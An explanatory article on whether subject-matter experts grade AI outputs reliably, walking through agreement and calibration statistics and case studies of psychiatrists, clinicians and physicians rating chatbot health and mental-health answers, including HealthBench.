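# Does subject-matter expertise make someone a reliable grader of AI outputs?

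## What it means for a grader to be reliable

In AI development, a grader is a person who judges the quality or correctness of an AI output, such as a diagnosis, a contract clause or a news summary. Developers train models to produce the kind of answer graders preferred, ask graders whether a model's answers are safe enough to release, and build benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from answers and scores that graders supplied. In each case the verdict stands in for the truth, so a mistake in it can affect the trained model, the release decision or later comparisons between models. Some developers use an LLM judge, a language model that does a grader's job, but they still depend on human verdicts. As Haldar and Hockenmaier note in *Rating Roulette* (2025), researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its scores with human scores, which they treat as the gold standard.

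Programming is a partial exception, because developers can run code to see whether it works. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their fields looks like, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on these professionals. The start-up Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a condensed matter physicist, and that experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

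Much of that spending is based on the assumption that knowing a subject makes someone good at grading answers about it. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim and could be true of only some subjects.

Testing whether expertise makes graders more reliable means comparing different sorts of people. A subject-matter expert (or expert) has professional training or long practice in the field the output is about. A trained generalist lacks that background but has learned how to evaluate through instructions, practice and feedback. A crowd worker has signed up online with little or no training in either the field or evaluation. Some graders don't fit neatly into one of these groups. One of the workers in 凤凰网's feature, a former journalist and content marketer who goes by Katya, took a job assessing conversations between a chatbot and people who seemed to be practising their English. She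 presumably knows a good deal about prose, but it is much less clear that she is an expert on language tutors. Her introductory video call was scheduled for 45 minutes after she signed the contract, which suggests she had little training in grading.

The word "reliable" is also ambiguous. In ordinary speech it covers several properties, and a grader can have some without the others. Agreement is how often graders give the same verdict. Accuracy is how often a verdict matches whatever counts as the right answer. Calibration is how well a grader's stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that turn out right. Statisticians use "reliability" to mean only consistency. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong.

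### Agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict. This flatters them whenever one verdict is much more common than the other, since two people who nearly always say "acceptable" will coincide most of the time even if neither has read the answers. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

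Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each assigned verdicts at random in their own usual proportions. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two graders grade the same 100 answers. Both accept 85, both reject 5, and they split on the other 10, with each grader alone in rejecting 5 of those. Observed agreement is high, at 0.90. But each grader accepted 90 answers and rejected 10, so by chance they would both accept 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of the answers and both reject 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

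If the same pair graded a more even pile, jointly accepting 45 answers, jointly rejecting 45 and again splitting evenly on 10, chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80, even though they disagreed exactly as often as before. A low kappa can therefore come from careless graders or from a pile in which nearly every answer deserves the same verdict, and it's worth finding out which before blaming the graders. In a more lopsided case described by Haldar and Hockenmaier, one label applies 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.905 and two graders who agree on 90% of the items have done slightly worse than chance.

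Cohen's kappa is designed for two graders and unordered labels. On a scale from 1 to 5, it treats a 4 against a 5 as just as large a disagreement as a 1 against a 5, so a weighted version penalises disagreements by their distance. A related measure, the intraclass correlation (ICC), is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between graders or leftover noise. An ICC of 0.70 means that 70% of the variation reflects the answers. Some versions don't count it as disagreement when a grader is uniformly harsher than the rest but puts the answers in the same order, and others do, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless its version is reported. The ICC will also be low when all the answers are about equally good, even if the graders' scores are close together, because there is little real variation to measure.

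Krippendorff's alpha is the most general of these agreement measures. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of graders and several kinds of scale. It can also be calculated with missing scores, which matters in large projects, where few graders score everything. Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.80 as the threshold for good agreement.

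Many studies don't compute any of these statistics. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a survey of 135 papers on machine-written text in which only 18% included an analysis of agreement. They also report that on SummEval, a benchmark of 1,700 machine-written summaries that people scored from 1 to 5, crowd workers reached a kappa of 0.492. The graders whom the benchmark's makers counted as experts reached 0.413 in their first round, which was lower than the crowd, and 0.713 in their second. Kappa measures only agreement, so it can't show whether the second-round scores were also more accurate.

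A grader can also disagree with themselves. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. In 38% of the repeats, the doctor's two estimates differed by more than 10 percentage points, and in 13% they differed by more than 20. People who run grading projects rarely show a grader the same answer twice, so they rarely learn how much of the disagreement between two graders comes from each grader's own inconsistency.

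### Averaging several graders

The usual cure for noisy graders is to hire more of them and average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of the average of k graders when a single grader has reliability r (an ICC, for instance):

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.40, three graders reach a combined reliability of 0.67 and six reach 0.80. Going from six to twelve raises it only to 0.89, so most of the gain comes from the first few added graders.

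The formula assumes that the graders are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Averaging cancels out independent errors but not shared ones. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever of two answers comes first on the screen. If every grader has this bias, a panel of fifty will have it too, and the panel will still show high agreement. As k grows, the average converges on the verdict that an unlimited number of similar graders would give, which may or may not be correct.

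Extra experts also add little when their judgments are highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, and concludes that in many cases consulting many experts isn't worthwhile. The formula gives a similar result. At r = 0.78, a second expert raises reliability to 0.88, while the fifth adds about 0.01. But graders of AI answers may be much less correlated. Psychiatrists grading chatbot answers on mental health, for example, agree poorly. In such cases extra graders are worth adding, at least to reduce noise.

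### Accuracy and what to check it against

Agreement does limit how accurate two graders can be on average. When they give yes-or-no verdicts and disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy can't exceed the share of verdicts they agree on plus half the share they disagree on. A pair that agrees on only 60% of answers can therefore average at most 80% accuracy. The graders with the kappa of 0.44 agreed on 90 answers out of 100. Despite that middling kappa, they could average 95% accuracy if all their shared verdicts were right, but they would average 5% if all of them were wrong. Low raw agreement therefore rules out high average accuracy, while high agreement is compatible with almost any level of accuracy.

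Closing the gap requires a reference standard to check the verdicts against, and these standards vary a lot in quality.

A later outcome is the most independent check on a grader, because it doesn't depend on any grader's opinion. Examples are whether the patient recovers, or whether an experiment the grader thought promising produces a result. But luck affects outcomes, and a sensible proposal can fail for mundane reasons, so it takes many cases to assess one person's judgement this way. Outcomes also arrive late, and only for things somebody tried. If a panel rejects a research idea and nobody pursues it, nobody learns whether the panel was wrong.

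Scoring graders against an answer key is quicker and gives an accuracy figure for every item at once. It works well where the right answer is settled, as in arithmetic, or where the experimenters planted the errors themselves. In most professional subjects, though, experts wrote the key and may have made mistakes, so a grader can be marked wrong for catching a mistake or marked right for sharing the key-writer's misconception.

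For much professional work neither is available. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, ask what outcome would reflect the quality of a film review, an instructor's grade or a magistrate's sentence. The common fallback is the consensus of a panel, sometimes called a silver standard, but they point out that people may agree on poor answers. In their example, if everybody doing mental multiplication first rounds the numbers to the nearest ten or hundred, the answers may converge without being correct. Graders might share a similar shortcut, such as trusting the longer answer or the one with citations. The test is also circular if the panel consists of the same sort of people as the grader being tested, because "accuracy" against its consensus is then really agreement.

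Even without a panel, one can check whether a person gives similar verdicts on similar cases and different verdicts on different ones. Weiss and colleagues combine the two in an index, the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency, and tested it on tasks with known right answers. They ranked 12 golfers by the index and by how close their putts came to the target, and the two rankings correlated at 0.68. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. Rankings by consensus followed true accuracy closely in both tasks. The samples were small, the tasks were simple, and golfers can see where the ball went. Still, the results suggest that consistency and consensus carry some information about accuracy if the group is broadly competent at the task, which is in doubt for graders of AI outputs.

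### Calibration

A grader who is sometimes wrong is much more useful if they know when they are likely to be wrong. Developers could then act on the confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to a second person. This only works if the grader's stated confidence matches their accuracy, so that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, puts a number on it. For each verdict, take the stated confidence as a figure between 0 and 1, subtract 1 if the verdict was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Consider a grader who says 90% every time and is right 70% of the time:

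0.70 × (0.90 − 1)² + 0.30 × (0.90 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

A grader with the same accuracy who says 70% every time scores 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap between 90% and 70%, and it is due entirely to overconfidence. Somebody who says 50% every time also scores 0.25, so by this measure the overconfident grader's probabilities are no better than saying 50% every time, despite the 70% accuracy.

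Saying 70% every time is well calibrated but not very helpful, because it doesn't show which verdicts to distrust. Suppose a third person grades with the same 70% overall accuracy, but says 90% on half of the answers and 50% on the other half, and is right 90% and 50% of the time on those halves. Their score is 0.17. All three graders are equally accurate, but only the third shows a developer which verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

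A grader can also be well calibrated but inaccurate. One who is right 55% of the time and reports 55% confidence is perfectly calibrated but barely better than a coin flip. Agreement between graders doesn't measure calibration, because two graders can give all the same verdicts while one is sure and the other is guessing.

### When experience produces sound judgement

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether experts deserve their reputation. Kahneman and Klein (2009) took up the question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose quick decisions tend to work. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They describe intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings up something the expert has learned. This produces skill only if the environment is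 regular enough that cues go with outcomes, and if the person has had an adequate chance to learn those regularities through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could spot infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, and at first couldn't explain how. Stock-pickers fail the first condition, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already be in the price. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

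The emphasis on the task rather than the person goes back to *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992), which argued that competence depends on five things: knowledge of the domain, certain psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. Someone with the first four can still perform badly if the task is unsuitable. Shanteau's review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges and personnel selectors. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear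 consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

The first of these conditions may well hold for grading AI outputs in many subjects. A drug dose, for example, is dangerous or safe for stable reasons that a physician can learn. The feedback condition is harder to meet. On one of her projects, Katya wrote model answers and long lists of criteria, which went to other workers for review. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for, and the project stopped after two days. Under that sort of arrangement, a grader who is consistently too lenient has no easy way of finding out, however many answers they grade.

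Some of what a physician learns from twenty years of watching patients get better or worse probably carries over to grading. But those years taught the physician to treat patients, who can answer questions and come back next week, while a grader judges a text that someone else will read. Expertise can be fractionated, so skill at treating patients may not bring skill at judging text. Training in evaluation, where graders practise on examples and hear how they did, is meant to supply the feedback on grading that clinical work did not.

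Some evidence from forecasting suggests that this kind of practice can matter more than knowing the subject. Mellers and colleagues describe the "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants in a series of tournaments on geopolitical questions. None were subject-matter experts in what they forecast, since the range of topics was too wide for anyone to master, but their Brier scores were roughly 30% better than those of US intelligence analysts on the same questions. However, they had been selected from thousands of participants, they worked in teams that examined their own failures, and their questions resolved clearly, which gave them the feedback that most graders lack. Their results therefore don't show that being a generalist is itself an advantage.

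Experts may not notice when they are making judgements outside the area where they are skilled. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school later showed that his assessments were close to worthless, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that subjective confidence is an unreliable guide to whether a judgement is valid. Meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers are exceptions. They are well calibrated in their own domains, and they all find out quickly and often whether they were right.

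All of this concerns intuitive judgement, but a grader need not rely on intuition. A pharmacist who looks up the maximum dose and compares it with the figure in the answer is checking a fact, and can do that well on the first day of grading. The pharmacist knows to check the dose because of their training. The psychological account is more worrying when nobody can break the verdict into such steps, and the grader has to read a long answer and judge whether it is good overall.

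## Psychiatrists rating mental health answers

Someone grading a mental health answer can rarely look up the right verdict. No laboratory test shows whether a reply to a suicidal person was good, and psychiatrists often disagree even about patients they have examined. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, clinicians' agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) cite those trials in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* and test how well psychiatrists agree when they grade a chatbot.

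The researchers wrote messages that a person in distress might send, covering ten risks such as supporting suicidal thoughts, reinforcing hallucinations and punishing behaviour typical of ADHD. The messages varied in severity and directness. In one, a drinker hints that an after-work routine has become "elaborate", and in another the drinker says outright that the hangovers are ruining work. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 answers.

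Three certified psychiatrists, labelled A, B and C, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience respectively, graded the answers. They began with a 90-minute norming session to review the rubric, practise on examples from outside the set and discuss their differences. Each then worked alone, without knowing which model had produced which answer, and scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

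Jafari and colleagues measured only agreement. They couldn't assess accuracy without a reference standard, and they couldn't assess calibration because they didn't ask the graders how confident they were.

### How far apart the scores were

The table gives the agreement on each factor and each psychiatrist's average score. The last column gives how many such graders' scores would need to be averaged to reach a reliability of 0.80, according to the Spearman-Brown formula.

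| Factor | ICC, single grader | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C | Graders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 18 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 16 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 16 |
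| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 12 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 11 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 10 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.147 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 | 11 |

An ICC below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline, and every factor falls well below that. The pooled figure of 0.269 slightly overstates agreement, since it is higher than the ICC of six of the eight factors. This is probably because pooling counts differences between factors as real variation. For example, all three psychiatrists gave lower scores for boundaries than for relevance, which raises the pooled figure but doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

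However, the ICC overstates how much the psychiatrists disagreed. This version of it falls when one rater is consistently harsher than the others. It also falls when the answers vary little in quality, and most of these answers scored well, particularly on harm. A typical score was only about half a point from the average of the three psychiatrists' scores for the same answer.

Alpha can be negative simply because some graders consistently score higher than others. The −0.203 on boundaries therefore doesn't establish Jafari and colleagues' interpretation, that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others tended to score it low. Suppose one grader gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, regardless of content. They differ by two points every time, whereas two scores drawn at random from all their scores would differ only about half the time. Observed disagreement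 is then about twice the chance level, which makes alpha about −1.

C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a 2 on boundaries. Jafari and colleagues point out that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but that is only slightly more often than C gave a 2 overall. C was hardly ranking the answers at all, rather than ranking them in the opposite order from A.

### The case against averaging

To find how many graders a project needs, the Spearman-Brown formula can be rearranged, with r as the reliability of one grader and R as the target:

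k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

Reaching a combined reliability of 0.80 would take about 11 psychiatrists for the pooled scores (0.80 × 0.731 / (0.269 × 0.20)) and about 42 for boundaries (0.80 × 0.913 / (0.087 × 0.20)). The three in the study reach 0.53 on the pooled scores and 0.22 on boundaries. All of these figures hold only if further psychiatrists would differ from one another about as much as these three did, and three people are too few to establish that.

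Jafari and colleagues raise a different objection to averaging, which is that the average may reflect no clinician's view. If A scores an answer 4 on boundaries and C scores it 2, the average is 3, which the rubric describes as an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still mildly over-directive, and neither psychiatrist thinks that. Jafari makes the same point in Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, saying it makes no difference whether a developer has "3, 10, or 1,000" experts if they don't agree. When the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, the responses split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. That suggests the disagreement isn't limited to the three raters, although the poll took place during a presentation of the findings.

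The formula doesn't resolve this objection. A developer with 42 graders would get a score that another 42 similar psychiatrists would roughly reproduce, but it could still be a score that nobody would defend. This matters little for active listening, where the psychiatrists' averages ran only from 3.54 to 3.94. It matters more for boundaries, where A and C want the model to behave differently. A developer has to decide which behaviour to train, and one who simply averages their scores makes that decision without considering it.

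Jafari and colleagues recommend that graders state their clinical outlook before they start, and that developers keep the scores from different outlooks separate. They also suggest sending a case to a human when graders strongly disagree. These proposals make sense if differences in outlook caused the scores to differ.

### Three clinical outlooks

The interviews are the main evidence that they did. A put safety first. An answer that avoided harm generally passed, even if it did little for the person, and A's scores were the highest overall. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe reply could still fail if it was cold enough to stop the person from trying again. C emphasised culture and development, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another, and gave the lowest scores on average.

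The interviews closely match the scores on boundaries. C reported giving a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few did. C reasoned that a model can't know how isolated its user is or what help is within reach, so it ought to state its limits. The 28 answers that C scored something other than 2 must have averaged about 3.6, so C did reward something in them. For A, it was enough that the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

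The account of C's outlook is less convincing on harm. In the appendix's rubric, higher scores on the two harm factors, severity and likelihood, mean less potential harm. A severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and 5 means no foreseeable harm. The methods section also describes 5 as the best score on every factor. But Jafari and colleagues write that higher scores on the harm factors indicate more potential harm. Since C's scores there were the highest, they conclude that C saw the answers as both more dangerous and less therapeutic than the others did.

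If C followed the rubric, C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C found the answers less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did. C would then have judged the answers safe but impersonal, with their limits poorly stated. That view is coherent, but Jafari and colleagues attribute a different one to C. C may instead have read the scale backwards, in which case part of the disagreement on harm comes from a mistake.

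### Which risks divided the psychiatrists most

Jafari and colleagues found that three psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide, self-harm and psychosis than about other risks. They measured disagreement by the average distance of each score from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores. It was 0.602 points for reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for supporting suicidal ideation, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.564 for colluding with delusions. The other six risks were between 0.461 and 0.495, with ADHD lowest. The paper describes a "high-stakes paradox", in which disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, where the researchers expected clearer safety constraints, but the psychiatrists disagreed about as much on the two psychosis risks.

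The pattern is probably real. The gap between suicidal ideation and ADHD was 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256), and seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. But the gap is small on a five-point scale, and comparing against the lowest of ten categories makes a difference easier to find. The measure also depends on how good the answers were. If nearly all the ADHD answers deserved a 4 or a 5, the psychiatrists had less room to disagree about them.

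The psychiatrists' disagreement also varied by model. GPT-5's answers produced the most disagreement on boundaries (0.921 points) and Grok-4's the most on empathy (0.684 points). A panel that agrees fairly well about one model may therefore agree less about another.

### Principled disagreement or error

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better measurement wouldn't resolve it. They are right that it wasn't all random. A gave a higher score than C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%, and inattention alone wouldn't produce 332 identical scores on boundaries. But a consistent difference isn't necessarily principled, since it can also come from two people reading an ambiguous instruction differently.

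The boundaries scale is ambiguous in this way. A 2 describes an answer that both gives no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. Many answers presumably recommended a professional and didn't overstep but gave no disclaimer, and no level on the scale fits them. C seems to have scored these answers on the missing disclaimer and A on the referral. If the rubric had included separate questions about disclaimers, overstepping and referrals, the two might have agreed on what nearly every answer contained. They would still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is necessary, but a developer can decide that once instead of having the graders decide it 360 times.

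Other patterns in the scores look like ordinary measurement problems. B's scores for empathy and for boundaries (clarity about the model's limits) correlated at 0.90, although the two qualities are quite different. B's averages on all eight factors also lay between 3.54 and 3.96. This suggests that B formed one overall impression and used it to score every factor. Across the psychiatrists, severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so these two factors were hardly distinct either.

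The study also lacks comparisons that would help separate differences in principle from error. Nobody graded the same answer twice, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't tell from their data how often a psychiatrist would have disagreed with themselves. The general practitioners who judged repeated heart failure cases disagreed with themselves quite often. Each outlook also had only one representative. To show that the outlook mattered rather than the individual, the researchers would need several psychiatrists with each outlook. Those who share an outlook should then agree more with each other than with the rest.

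The study had no comparison group without a norming session, so it is unclear whether the 90-minute session helped. Jafari and colleagues doubt that a longer session would have helped much, and they worry that graders would just converge on a shared position. That is a real risk whenever graders discuss their verdicts, but the study didn't test for it.

The interviews can't fill these gaps. Interviewers asked the psychiatrists to explain their scores after the grading, and most people can give sensible reasons for what they have already done. The researchers then searched the transcripts for explanations of the statistical patterns, a method that can produce explanations even for misread scores. Jafari and colleagues found that C's outlook explained C's harm scores, even though they had the direction of the scale wrong.

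### Narrower questions

Another study also found low agreement among clinicians. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning they found a chatbot's replies to simulated vulnerable users. The single-grader ICC was 0.31, close to the pooled figure for the three psychiatrists.

Clinicians can do much better, even on suicide. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six psychologists, counsellors and therapists grade 90 simulated conversations in which many of the users were at risk of suicide. Three of them graded each conversation, using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The graders had training beforehand and feedback after each batch of 30. Their alpha was 0.77.

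This rubric settles in advance the question that divided A and C, because a chatbot loses marks if it doesn't remind the user that it is an AI. The high alpha therefore shows that clinicians can apply a policy consistently, but not whether the policy is right. All six graders also worked for Spring Health, the company that built the benchmark, and may have shared its way of thinking. Even so, when they disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

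*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the wording of a rating item affects agreement. Four trained psychology students marked whether a chatbot had told a delusional user to stop the conversation and seek professional help. Their alpha was only 0.17, because some of them counted any recommendation of treatment. The researchers then split the item in two. Two coders agreed with a kappa of 0.90 on whether the chatbot had explicitly told the user to limit or stop using it, and 0.68 on whether it had recommended professional help at all. The second round used fewer people and only a sample of the replies, so the two rounds aren't fully comparable, but the improvement is very large.

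Psychiatrists also tend to agree with each other on narrow questions outside AI grading. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists read 1,048 sets of clinical notes and agreed in 90.4% of cases on whether the notes contained enough information for a diagnosis. That raw percentage includes some agreement due to chance.

### Emotional support and empathy

Breaking a judgement into parts helps with some parts more than others. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. They defined nine behaviours in three groups: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's account of what happened and who was to blame. Graders marked whether each behaviour was present, then rated how strong it was.

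Two clinically trained graders from a university counselling programme scored 60 replies. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on soothing, 0.69 on reframing and 0.40 on endorsing, with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.64 for endorsing. Chi and colleagues worry most about endorsing, since a warm reply can assure someone that a friend clearly doesn't respect them when the model has only the user's account. Endorsing is also harder to spot, because a grader has to decide whether the reply states a guess about another person's motives as fact or merely repeats what the user said.

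These figures aren't directly comparable with the psychiatrists' ICCs, because each combines three behaviours, which evens out some of the noise, and Chi and colleagues chose replies that varied widely in how much they endorsed. The comparison with non-experts is more informative, because 94 crowd workers graded the same pool of replies with a version of the same rubric. Their single-grader ICCs were 0.29, 0.27 and 0.08. By majority vote, they found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. On these behaviours, the experts agreed with each other much more than the untrained crowd workers did, but there were only two experts.

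Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared experts, crowd workers and LLM judges on the same 200 conversations. People, not models, had written the supportive replies. Three experts in communication answered 21 questions from four frameworks, one of them devised by the researchers, after at most a brief introduction to each. The median kappa between experts was 0.58. They agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77) or tried to explore the other person's experience (0.76), and much less on whether it communicated an understanding of that person's feelings (0.29). All three experts co-wrote the paper and one had trained with another, so unconnected experts might agree less.

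The crowd's average scores agreed with the experts' median scores at a median kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.60 for an LLM judge. The LLM judge had an advantage because its prompt included three examples with the experts' scores. Crowd workers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. For 48% of the replies that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated or understood the person's feelings. No two experts differed in that way, but some conversations had as many as eleven crowd workers, which makes one outlying rating more likely.

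Kumar and colleagues argue that training crowd workers doesn't close the gap with experts. One of the four sets of conversations came with scores from freelancers who had received up to an hour of training and feedback on 100 practice items. Their kappa with the experts was 0.51 on exploring the other person's experience, compared with 0.76 among the experts. But their average kappa with the experts across the three questions in that set's framework was 0.53, compared with 0.23 to 0.35 for the crowds on the other three frameworks. The conversations and scales also differed, so this is only weak evidence that a little training in evaluation brings non-experts closer to experts.

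The same study also compared the experts' scores with ratings from the people who received the replies, a rare check from outside the profession. Under one framework, graders judged how a reply would make its recipient feel. On six of the nine questions, the crowd's scores matched the recipients' ratings better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that crowd workers and recipients may both simply rate generously, which would bring their scores closer even if the crowd had no insight into how recipients felt. But if the task is to predict how the recipient felt, the recipient's own rating is the natural reference standard, and by that standard the experts were less accurate than the crowd, despite agreeing well with one another.

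## Physicians applying rubrics to health answers

Answers about physical health should be easier to grade than emotional support, because graders can often check claims against medical guidelines, dose limits and lists of warning signs. A developer can make grading easier still by replacing the overall score with a list of specific points to check. OpenAI did this on a large scale in HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations released in May 2025.

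HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that 262 physicians practising in 60 countries helped build HealthBench, and that each of its 5,000 conversations has its own physician-written rubric. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, so an answer might gain points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and lose them for suggesting a wait until morning. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in total, and that an LLM, GPT-4.1, rather than a physician, judges whether each answer meets them.

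To check the model's grading, OpenAI had physicians apply 34 "consensus criteria," which recur across many conversations. HealthBench's agreement figures cover only these 34, so they don't show whether a second physician would accept the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

### How often the physicians agreed

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Each physician judged whether an answer met a criterion, and usually only one other physician judged the same case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

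Much of the 77.5% raw agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of all the verdicts were "met". Chance agreement is therefore 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. This is approximate because it assumes the same pass rate for every physician and every criterion. Still, it is not far above the psychiatrists' pooled ICC of 0.27, even though a yes-or-no question should be easier than a five-point scale. Two physicians who disagree on 22.5% of cases also can't average more than about 89% accuracy, because one of them must be wrong in each disagreement.

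Little of the disagreement came from a few unusual physicians. Differences in leniency between physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and dropping the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians also didn't agree more when grading within their own specialty. However, Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

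The paper treats most of the remaining variance, 81.8% of the total, as noise specific to the case. This overstates the noise because the statistical model has no term for the answer itself, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between answers that both physicians noticed. The variance from physicians disagreeing about the same case is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, while the supposed noise has a variance of 0.148. Roughly a quarter of that supposed noise therefore seems to be differences in quality that graders ought to pick up.

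Disagreement among graders was most clearly linked to missing information. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders split about as often when medicine had no settled answer (13.4% of cases) as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%), but they split on 28.0% of cases when missing context or ambiguous phrasing left them to guess at the user's situation. The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, though, and the comparison doesn't adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying.

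### GPT-4.1 against the physicians

OpenAI compared the model's verdicts with the physicians' using macro F1, a measure that stops a judge from scoring well by saying "met" every time. For each of the two verdicts,

F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + judge only + physician only)

where "both" is the number of cases in which the judge and the physician gave that verdict, and the other terms count the cases in which only one of them did. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". A judge who always said "met" would get 0.87 on the first and 0 on the second, for a macro F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

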